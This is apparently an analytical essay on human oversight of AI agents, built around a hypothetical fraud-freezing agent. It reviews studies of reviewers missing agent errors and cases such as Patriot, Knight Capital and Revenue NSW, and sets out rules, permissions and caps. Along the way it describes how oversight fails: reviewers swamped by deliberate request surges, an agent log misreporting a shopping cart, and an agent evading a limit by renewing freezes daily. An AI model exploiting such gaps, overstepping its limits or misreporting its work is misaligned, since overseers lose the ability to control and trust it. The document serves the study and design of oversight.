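Reviewers pay less attention when mistakes are rare. If one freeze in 20 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 freezes a day finds ten mistakes a day. If the company improves the agent until one in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer finds about one mistake in a working week and comes to think checking is a waste of time. Passi and Singh therefore warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

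Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of how quickly this can happen. Some of their tasks contained an obvious fault that made the required test fail. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did no better overall after meeting an obvious fault than before, so the result needs testing again before anyone relies on it.

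The evidence on confidence is firmer. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore cannot find inattentive reviewers by asking them how sure they are. Counting mouse movements would not work either, because participants who fixed the fault spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps while reading. Eye movements and heart measurements were also unreliable.

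Bainbridge's operators lose situation awareness as well as attention. The standard definition of this is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. A fraud analyst with good situation awareness sees that freezes have doubled since noon, knows that an employer has changed the format of its wage payments, and expects another wave when the evening shift gets paid. An analyst who returns to the screen after an hour sees only a list of frozen accounts.

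Overseers need skill, which fades without use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but one would expect this trend, since it takes some skill to guess where code is likely to be wrong. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything.

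### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that working with agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. An analyst who used to investigate ten accounts a day now watches an agent investigate 200. With less practice in looking for evidence and weighing explanations, the analyst becomes a worse judge of the agent's work and lets more mistakes through. If the company then trains the agent on the analyst's decisions, each wrong freeze the analyst leaves in place counts as a success. Training could then favour short, confident case notes that tired people accept, which would make later mistakes harder to spot.

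There is good evidence that people oversee agents badly, but much less that overseeing agents makes them worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. They rely on older research about automation, workers' accounts, and studies of people who use chatbots. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence about whether a fraud analyst will miss more errors over time. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. Their agreement with Passi and Singh, and with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, is also weaker support than it seems, because Samir Passi co-wrote all three works.

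Dissanayake and colleagues' results don't clearly support the claim either. Participants who often delegated work to agents fixed about as many silent faults as those who rarely did. If frequent use wore people down, the frequent users should have done worse, although they may have been better programmers to begin with. Participants also improved during the experiment, fixing 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their first results.

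That improvement gives some support to an objection Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiment suggests another reply, since participants improved after somebody told them what they had missed, and an analyst whose mistakes nobody discovers never gets that feedback.

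A company could test the claim by giving its analysts a set of cases to investigate without the agent, then repeating the test after they have spent a year watching the agent. It would compare the change in their performance with that of a similar team that kept investigating by hand.

### How people watch agents in practice

The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them. When they did look, they skimmed, and they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little partly because they assigned work in small pieces, which they could review quickly at the end.

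Stepping in often failed as well. Some developers found that correcting an agent halfway did not get it back on track, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A developer can do that because a bad draft of a program harms nobody, but restarting a fraud agent would not undo what it had already told an employer about a suspected theft.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews describe the developers' habits and do not measure how many errors they missed.

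The first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closer to such a measurement. Its 12 participants ran three web tasks at the same time, as an analyst might follow several cases, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed all three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two, and the participant believed the log. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changed the prices. Two participants learned of this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

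Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their later display only on finished runs. It sped up checking but hardly improved accuracy. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results both with the display and with the ordinary log. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but an enforcement agency should test such a display on its own staff before relying on it.

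In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise AI agents that operate websites and programs as a person does. The agents ran on live websites under four different oversight arrangements. Using an arrangement built around a plan was associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but people's ability to correct such an action once it was visible did not improve as much. Whether participants stepped in depended both on the controls they had and on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

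This is a reason to prevent an enforcement agent's bad actions rather than rely on somebody to catch them. However, the participants were ordinary website users, and a trained analyst may recognise more of the risky moments in a fraud case.

### The Patriot missile incidents of 2003

Long before AI agents existed, trained professionals supervised automated air defences and could step in. Patriot is a US system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and shoots down enemy missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

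The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed the incidents and found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion. But in the 30 days the review covers, Patriot faced nine enemy missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With that many flights, software that mistook one in 20,000 for a missile would target about two friendly aircraft.

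Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes an Army investigation into why the crews had relied on the system so heavily. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and the operators' training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed routines, in a culture Hawley sums up as "trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

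An Army briefing said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

In Passi and Singh's terms, the crews had a means of intervention but lacked knowledge, because no one had taught them how the software failed. They also had too little observation, because poor communication links could leave a Patriot battery almost isolated, without the information that other radars had about the same aircraft.

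More alert crews might not have saved the two aircraft. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish exact causes. In a later report on Patriot, the US think tank CNAS (2017) described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The automation also did what it was built for, as none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board still recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed, but warned against putting too much blame on crews who had done what the Army taught them.

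### Alerts, displays, rotation and practice

An alert works best when it tells the reviewer what is wrong and what they can do about it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants readily recognised faults when the required test failed and a comment explained the problem. They also could not move on until the test passed. A fraud team's alert could read "Rent due from this frozen account at midnight", with one button to let the rent through and another to lift the freeze.

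Every alert in that experiment pointed to a real fault, but in fraud work many would be false. Reviewers who get too many alerts will dismiss them out of the same fatigue that sets in with approvals, so the software needs to choose carefully which cases to raise. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, purpose-built detectors found four to eight times as many false reports of success as the best language-model judge did, for the same amount of human review.

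Alerts cover only the errors that somebody anticipated. For the rest, Passi and Singh recommend displays that focus on a few telling signs. One researcher in the biology laboratory checks an analysis of walking flies with a single graph, which has one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines rise and fall together, the researcher can see in seconds, without reading a log, that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

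The graph can miss some errors, though. One of the programming languages in use numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame and the graph will still look plausible. Using the graph this way is also one expert's habit, and nobody compared how many errors it catches with how many a full log would. A fraud team might make a similar graph of freezes per hour and complaints from victims. If freezes rise while complaints stay level, the agent may be reacting to payday instead of theft.

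Rotation is meant to protect attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shared shifts and regular moves between watching an agent and other work, but they do not test any of these. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate late in their sessions, which gives the idea some indirect support. Rotation also reduces situation awareness, because the person who takes over does not know what happened in the past hour. The outgoing analyst could stay for ten minutes to explain which freezes look doubtful and why.

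To remedy lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. The evidence is again indirect. Better programmers fixed more silent faults, and participants improved after seeing their own results, but neither finding comes from a trial of regular practice.

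The fraud team could run such a trial with little extra work. Half of its analysts would spend one morning a week investigating accounts from the raw records, including a few old cases in which the agent is known to have been wrong. They would learn the same day which cases they had misjudged. The other half would start three months later. If by then the first group had caught no more of the agent's wrong freezes than the second, the company could use those mornings for something else.

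## When agents act faster than people can respond

Speed defeats oversight in three ways. An action may take effect before anyone can stop it, there may be more actions than people can review, or each action may look harmless while the damage adds up. Practice can make an analyst better at spotting a wrong freeze, but it helps little if the harm is complete within seconds or if 400 other cases are waiting. Hiring more reviewers deals with the volume, but it does not speed up anyone's reactions or reveal patterns to people who each look at single cases.

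### The time a person needs

A person can prevent the harm from an action only if this condition holds:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the decision to take effect < time until the harm cannot be undone

Suppose an analyst needs one minute to notice a case, six to read the file and one to decide, and the account system needs another minute to carry out the decision, for a total of nine minutes. If thieves empty the account four minutes after the stolen money arrives, a freeze that needs the analyst's approval comes too late. But if the agent freezes the account by itself at 2 p.m., and the money belongs to the teacher whose rent is due at midnight, the analyst has plenty of time to lift the freeze before the deadline.

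ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

To let people respond before harm is done, an organisation can speed up their response, for example by letting an analyst stop the agent before looking for the cause. It can also delay the harm. For example, a bank that holds large outgoing transfers for an hour gives its analysts time to phone the customer.

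### How many reviewers the cases need

For large numbers of actions, the calculation is about staffing:

reviewers on duty = cases per hour × hours per case ÷ share of time each reviewer is busy

Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 actions an hour and refer 2% of them to a person. At six minutes each, those 400 cases an hour require 40 hours of review every hour. Cases do not arrive evenly, so reviewers need some slack. If each reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the company needs 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 reviewers on duty at once. Covering nights and weekends as well would take more than 200 employees working 40-hour weeks.

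If a company's agents refer 400 doubtful cases an hour to 10 reviewers who spend 80% of their time reviewing, each case gets only 72 seconds. That is enough to read a summary but not to call the customer. To keep six minutes for each case, the company would have to cut referrals to 80 an hour and let its agents settle the other 320 themselves.

Managers may be tempted to save money by cutting spare capacity. The table shows the average wait in a standard queueing model, in which the 400 cases arrive at random times and some take longer than others.

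| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before someone opens a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 3 seconds |
| 44 | 91% | 39 seconds |
| 42 | 95% | 2 minutes |
| 41 | 98% | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait rises so steeply because reviewers cannot use idle time to work on cases that have not yet arrived. Once a backlog forms, only spare capacity can clear it. If 400 cases normally arrive each hour and 30 extra ones arrive at once, a team of 50 reviewers, which can handle 500 an hour, catches up in 18 minutes. A team of 41 can handle 410 and needs three hours, during which more bursts will probably arrive.

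A large enough surge of requests would overwhelm even 50 reviewers. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals who hijacked access to AI models generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If a monitoring system referred 2% of those requests to human reviewers, they would have about 4,000 cases to check, which would take 400 hours at six minutes each. An attacker could also create such a surge deliberately to hide one important case among thousands of trivial ones.

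### Damage that single cases do not reveal

Suppose a cleaner receives small payments from fourteen households every Friday, and the fraud agent freezes the account for an hour each time. Each week a different reviewer sees a short freeze with a plausible reason and leaves it in place. After a year, the cleaner has been unable to pay for groceries on fifty Fridays, even though every reviewer made a defensible decision. Counting freezes per customer would have revealed the problem within a month.

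An inspector who visits occasionally can find such patterns only after they have done harm. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee agents and intervene in their actions. They are writing about the EU's AI Act, but a bank's quarterly audits have the same limitation if an agent can freeze thousands of accounts between them.

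### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, all three problems occurred together at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the code again.

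When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions that it had not meant to take, and it lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that named the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as the market opened. However, their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop any orders.

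Staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault while the router stayed connected. One attempted repair made the problem worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked and those servers then started running the old code too.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but the SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance on when to do so. Without it, an engineer might reasonably have hesitated to cut off a major broker from the market. The SEC also named a control that would not have depended on people's reactions, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Any one of the 4 million trades would have looked to a reviewer like an ordinary purchase or sale.

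Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). It bore much of the cost of its mistake, but it also moved prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. When an enforcement agent makes a comparable mistake, most of the harm falls on the people whose accounts or benefits it blocks.

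### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

Knight's router malfunctioned, but the program at the centre of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 followed its user's instructions. According to the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

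The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The pause gave buyers a chance to return before the next sale pushed the price down again, but it did not give a person time to investigate. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in a later version of the study that the software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades happen. An auction then sets a new starting price.

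CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause with helping the recovery, pointing out that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME Group has an interest in praising its own software, and low prices might have attracted buyers even without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the end of that selling can't explain why the recovery began. The timing and the comparison with shares are good evidence that the pause helped, but not conclusive, because they come from a single afternoon.

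Many individual shares fared worse, with more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities taking place between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. US regulators responded with a longer pause for single stocks. Under the rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five. This gives traders enough time to check whether a price reflects news or a mistake.

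### When automatic systems react to each other

The fund's program sold faster when trading was heavy, as if heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more sales. But fast traders' programs were reselling the same contracts to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the fund's program would aim to sell 9,000 a minute. If resale among the fast traders doubled the volume, it would aim to sell 18,000. Its sales lowered the price further and gave the fast traders more reason to sell.

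Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their later analysis found that the most active of them traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Watching one of these programs on an ordinary day would therefore have given little warning that it would help worsen a crash.

Enforcement agents could form a similar loop. Suppose a payment company's agent freezes an account on weak evidence and reports the freeze to a shared database. A bank's agent treats the report as a sign of fraud and freezes the same customer's current account. The payment company's agent then finds the bank's freeze and raises its own fraud score from 0.6 to 0.9. Neither agent has new evidence about the customer, but each freeze now seems to confirm the other, and an analyst at either company would see two institutions in agreement.

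The loop can also run between a company's agent and thieves. If the agent freezes accounts that receive more than ten payments in an afternoon, the thieves' software can spread the money over more accounts, with nine payments each. The company lowers its threshold to eight, the thieves move to seven, and each round freezes the accounts of more innocent customers, such as people collecting money for a holiday. Because both sides can adjust within minutes, the threshold could end up far from anything a manager would have approved. A pause helps here too, if the company lets the agent change the threshold only once a day, after a person has received the figures on wrongly frozen accounts.

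### Automatic network defence

In computer security, software already restricts people's accounts and machines without waiting for approval. Microsoft Defender, for example, combines signals from e-mail, user accounts and devices. When these signals indicate an attack in progress, it can suspend an employee's account, block a device's communications or isolate a computer from the network.

A case published by Microsoft shows how the time condition applies to software. An employee of QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file, and Defender detected suspicious activity at 9:23:20 a.m. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and choose a response, another 14 to start isolating the computer, and 12 to finish. The whole process took 128 seconds and required no action from QNET's security team. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to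 steal passwords and gain lasting access to the computer. That is plausible, but Microsoft chose the case to promote the feature, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done in the next ten minutes.

The speed of attacks supports automatic action more in some cases than in others. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to others. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that attackers in one intrusion began taking data within four minutes. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) reports that even the fastest attacks analysed by the security company Palo Alto Networks took 72 minutes to reach data theft, down from nearly five hours. An analyst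 who needs 15 minutes to respond can stop an average attack if they are awake and see the alert at once, but they can't stop the fastest ones.

Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The interval shrank largely because the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that the change makes traditional, human-speed review of alerts obsolete, but the 22-second figure measures how soon the second group gets in, not how soon it does damage.

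Kutscher also reports that attackers spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. People were slow to act in those intrusions because they hadn't noticed them, so responding faster to alerts would not have helped.

### Wrongful blocking

Microsoft says that at least 99% of Defender's containment actions are correct. At that rate, a company that has five computers isolated a year can expect a mistake about once in twenty years, but 100,000 actions across many customers would still include up to 1,000 mistakes. The figure is based on Microsoft's own classification of its results and excludes attacks that Defender misses.

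An average can hide mistakes that happen all at once. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft updated Defender's malware detection, which is separate from the function that isolates computers. The update flagged legitimate certificates from DigiCert, a company whose certificates computers use to decide which websites and programs to trust. Defender removed the flagged certificates from some machines (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Microsoft had written the detection rule quickly to protect customers after criminals obtained other DigiCert certificates, and had made it too broad.

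People at some organisations then added to the damage by believing the alerts and rebuilding entire systems that had nothing wrong with them. They had time to check, since Microsoft corrected the rule within days, but an alarm from trusted software made a drastic response seem urgent.

Attackers may also try to trigger automatic defences. A paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that under certain conditions attackers could use Microsoft Defender's automatic response to disable an organisation's user accounts, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

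Security staff remain cautious about AI. In a Darktrace survey reported in *Chapter 3*, 74% of respondents said they were limiting AI's freedom to act until it could explain its outputs better. Kiteworks' *2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners in a SANS survey saw significant shortcomings in AI-driven detection and response. Darktrace and Kiteworks both sell security products, and neither figure measures how often AI blocks the wrong person.

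### Whether speed is necessary

Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, argues that agents take too many actions for humans to approve. DraftKings handles trillions of transactions, and its agents will increasingly deal directly with other agents. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," Maybury said, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *How to run a company*. The staffing formula shows that Maybury is right about single transactions. One person spending one second on each would need more than 30,000 years of continuous work to review a trillion transactions.

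However, few of those transactions result in a penalty. A company whose agents screen 20,000 payments an hour might permanently close only eight accounts in that time. If each closure took half an hour to review, the company would need five reviewers, each busy 80% of the time. It could afford that, so being unable to have people approve every payment is no reason to close accounts without human approval.

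The opposing argument is that organisations often choose speed when nothing requires it. Hartzog and colleagues argue that some inefficiency is itself a safeguard. The benefits scandals in Michigan and Australia support this view. Both concerned past payments, so the alleged debts would not have grown if an official had taken another month to check them. Acting automatically saved the agencies staff time but harmed the people they accused.

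But delay also does harm. A fraud victim waits longer for compensation, an innocent claimant stays under suspicion, and a speeding fine that arrives after a year probably does less to change how someone drives. An agency can therefore take days or weeks over a decision that can wait, but it can't leave the file in a queue for two years.

Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero makes a different distinction, also reported by Oreskovic. An agent can do a lot on its own when a question has a clear answer, but people are hard to remove when the decision needs judgement. This distinction helps with a tax sum, which an agent can get right at any speed, but leaves open what to do about fourteen payments from strangers, which need both judgement and a response within minutes.

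How urgent a task is depends on what gets worse during the wait:

| Task | What gets worse during a wait | What software may need to do at once | What a person can decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computer | The attack can spread within seconds or minutes | Isolate the computer | Whether to wipe it, and whether the employee broke a rule |
| Suspected stolen payment | The money can leave within minutes | Hold the transfer | Whether to return the money or close the account |
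| Runaway trading program | Losses grow every second | Stop its orders | Whether the firm deserves a penalty |
| Suspected benefit fraud | Possible overpayments grow with each payment date | Usually nothing | Whether to stop payments or demand money back |
| Tax audit | Usually little for months | Nothing | Whether to open the audit |
| Speeding fine | Almost nothing for days | Nothing | Whether the driver had a good excuse |
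| Arrest for a past fraud, based on a face match | Usually little, unless the suspect is about to flee or commit another offence | Nothing | Whether other evidence supports the match |

In the urgent rows, software has to stop something from happening, but it doesn't have to decide just as quickly whether somebody is guilty. In Angela Lipps's case, the fraud was already complete when the software matched her face, so delaying the arrest would not have caused any more money to be lost.

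### Separating the urgent act from the final decision

With an interim measure, the software does the least that will stop the harm, and a person makes the decision with lasting consequences. Microsoft Defender's automatic isolation of a computer has most of the features one would want in such a measure. It affects only the machine involved and leaves it connected to the security services that staff need for their investigation. It also ends automatically after a set period, and staff can end it sooner, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports.

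Whether a measure is justified can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose a flagged account has a 15% chance of holding stolen money, and that $2,000 will disappear if the company does nothing. Freezing the account saves an expected $300 (0.15 × $2,000). If an hour's freeze costs an honest customer $5 in inconvenience, the expected cost is $4.25 (0.85 × $5), so the company should freeze the account. If the freeze lasts past midnight and a failed rent payment costs an honest customer $400, the expected cost rises to $340 (0.85 × $400). The overnight freeze does more harm than good unless somebody reviews the case in the meantime.

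Permanent closure fails the test at any hour, because once the money is frozen, closing the account today prevents no more losses than closing it tomorrow, and a wrong closure harms the customer far more than a wrong freeze. The calculation works only if the company counts the customer's losses as well as its own. A company that has to refund stolen money but pays nothing when a freeze makes a customer miss rent will tend to freeze too many accounts for too long.

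Interim measures give reviewers several hours instead of four minutes to decide each case, so they can spread a busy period over the day. The amount of review stays the same, and reviewers still need enough time to get through all of it. If agents freeze 400 accounts an hour for eight hours, 3,200 customers are left waiting. Ten reviewers who spend six minutes on each case and are busy 80% of the time can handle 640 of them in those eight hours.

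The default determines what happens to the other 2,560. If unreviewed freezes expire, some thieves get the stolen money, and the company soon notices the harm from having too few reviewers. If the freezes continue, that harm falls on honest customers, and the company may hardly notice it. Expiry is therefore the better default for most accounts, although thieves who learn that a freeze lasts 24 hours can wait. The company could let agents extend the freeze when there is strong evidence of theft, such as a complaint from the person who sent the money.

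Repeated extensions can turn an interim measure into a penalty that nobody decided to impose. Thirty consecutive 24-hour freezes have much the same effect as closing an account for a month, though each looks temporary. If a person had to approve the third freeze of any account within a month, the cleaner's case would reach a reviewer after two Friday freezes instead of fifty, and the reviewer could ask who the fourteen households are.

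## Limits and automatic checks set before the agent acts

A person over the loop must write rules before the agent freezes any accounts, such as "a person must approve an account's third freeze in a month." Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. After the agent has worked under the rules for a while, the person inspects what happened and revises them. People still approve and monitor some actions, because some of the rules determine when the agent must call in a reviewer.

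### What a person writes down

Baum and colleagues call the person's written instructions a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. For the fraud agent, they might look like this:

- **Purposes:** stop stolen money from leaving, but give people's access to wages and rent money priority over catching small thefts.
- **Boundaries:** read transactions and freeze accounts for up to 24 hours, but never contact an employer.
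- **Values:** people live on the money in their accounts, so a doubtful freeze should leave them enough for food and rent.
- **Referral conditions:** call a reviewer if the evidence conflicts, the sum is large, the case is unlike earlier ones, or the overall pattern of freezes has changed.

The values are for cases the rules do not cover. A rule that exempts accounts receiving wages does not cover pensions, but an agent that also has the reason for the rule may exempt accounts receiving pensions too. Baum and colleagues therefore warn against reducing the agenda to a closed list of rules.

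They also expect the first version to be incomplete. In their main example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is defensible because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But after a week, most of the refusals have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about supervising students but never wrote that down, and notices the omission only after seeing the week's refusals together.

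This approach builds on meaningful human control, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour depends on the reasons of the people whose purposes it should serve, so it would act differently if those reasons were different. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to answer for it.

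A fraud team can test for tracking by adding protection for rent payments to the agenda, rerunning last week's cases and checking whether the freezes change. If they don't, the agenda has no effect on the agent. Tracing fails if the only person who understood the thresholds has left the company.

Tracking has to cover long-term aims as well as immediate ones. A self-driving car can slow down, merge and give way correctly at every moment and still fail to act on its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

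### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues name four ways in which anticipatory oversight can fail:

- **Specification failure:** the agenda is incomplete or wrong. For example, nobody wrote that a pension deserves the same protection as wages.
- **Translation failure:** the agenda is sound, but the software cannot turn it into something the agent can use. The team writes "avoid hardship", and the system has only a field for the maximum length of a freeze.
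- **Compliance failure:** the agent has a usable limit and breaks it, for example by renewing a 24-hour freeze every day.
- **Inspection failure:** nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda, or the record is unreadable.

Specification failures and failures to follow the agenda need different remedies. Adding a sentence to the agenda after every wrong freeze will correct specification failures, but it will not help when the agent ignores the sentences already there.

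One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. A company can have a well-written agenda, regular inspections and a full archive of revisions without any change in how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues accept this risk but argue that their approach makes the illusion easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons can be told apart from a compliance checklist, as can an inspection of patterns from the filing of logs. The person in charge must also answer for the results, even if the paperwork is in order.

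The reply is only partly convincing, because somebody outside the team still has to look for the illusion, even if it is easier to detect. Revenue NSW, which collects fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, used an automated system to issue garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over a debtor's money. In March 2019 it added a human review step. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, the state's Ombudsman found that the process remained defective for another three years because the staff making the decisions lacked a clear and complete basis for them.

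Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents probably do not meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight, and that organisations should defer high-risk uses until they do. Their argument is philosophical and they report no trial, but it is a good reason not to rely only on an agent's grasp of the agenda. Some limits do not depend on the agent's understanding, because other software enforces them.

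### Narrow permissions

A permission can name only a tool, such as "freeze account", or it can also fix the details, such as which account and for how long. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by counting the unneeded actions each type of permission would allow. They took 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and generated 10,471 possible actions, most of which the tasks did not need. They weighted an irreversible action affecting money or another person 27 times as heavily as reading the wrong file.

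Permissions that named only the tools left 35.5% of this weighted total open, compared with 0.2% when they also fixed exact details, such as amounts and recipients. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment. If it is allowed to "update payments", it can also redirect a different payment to a stranger.

No real team will reach 0.2%, because Sharma and colleagues wrote the exact permissions from the tasks' known solutions. Even so, these permissions blocked some actions the tasks required. Four existing systems that generate or predict permissions left between 8% and 13% open in their standard versions.

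Tight limits also make agents less effective and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without the kind of restrictions that large organisations use. Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by up to 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose, by up to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. A fraud team that sets tight limits can expect to finish some cases by hand.

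In that experiment the operating system enforced the limits, so an agent could not bypass them by arguing. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of enforcement outside the model as one of the challenges that agents pose for compliance with EU law. But even when limits are perfectly enforced, an agent allowed to freeze any suspicious account for 24 hours can still mistake a teacher for a thief and freeze the wrong account.

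### Caps on the number and size of penalties

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the 2010–11 financial year and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. The orders emptied some people's accounts, including those of welfare recipients with no other income. A yearly cap on the number of orders would have forced a manager to approve each increase and given the agency a chance to check who was losing the money.

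Revenue NSW eventually set a minimum balance that garnishee orders could not touch, which was 587.50 Australian dollars at the time of the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW The lawfulness of its garnishee order process*. This rule is easy to enforce and prevents the worst outcome, an empty account, but it doesn't check whether the order is justified. Someone with 2,000 dollars in the bank could still lose 1,412.50 dollars to an order that nobody should have issued.

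In September 2018, the agency also began using a machine learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government special report Annexure A*. This can protect people whom the fixed minimum balance does not, but unlike the minimum balance, it works only if the model recognises them as vulnerable.

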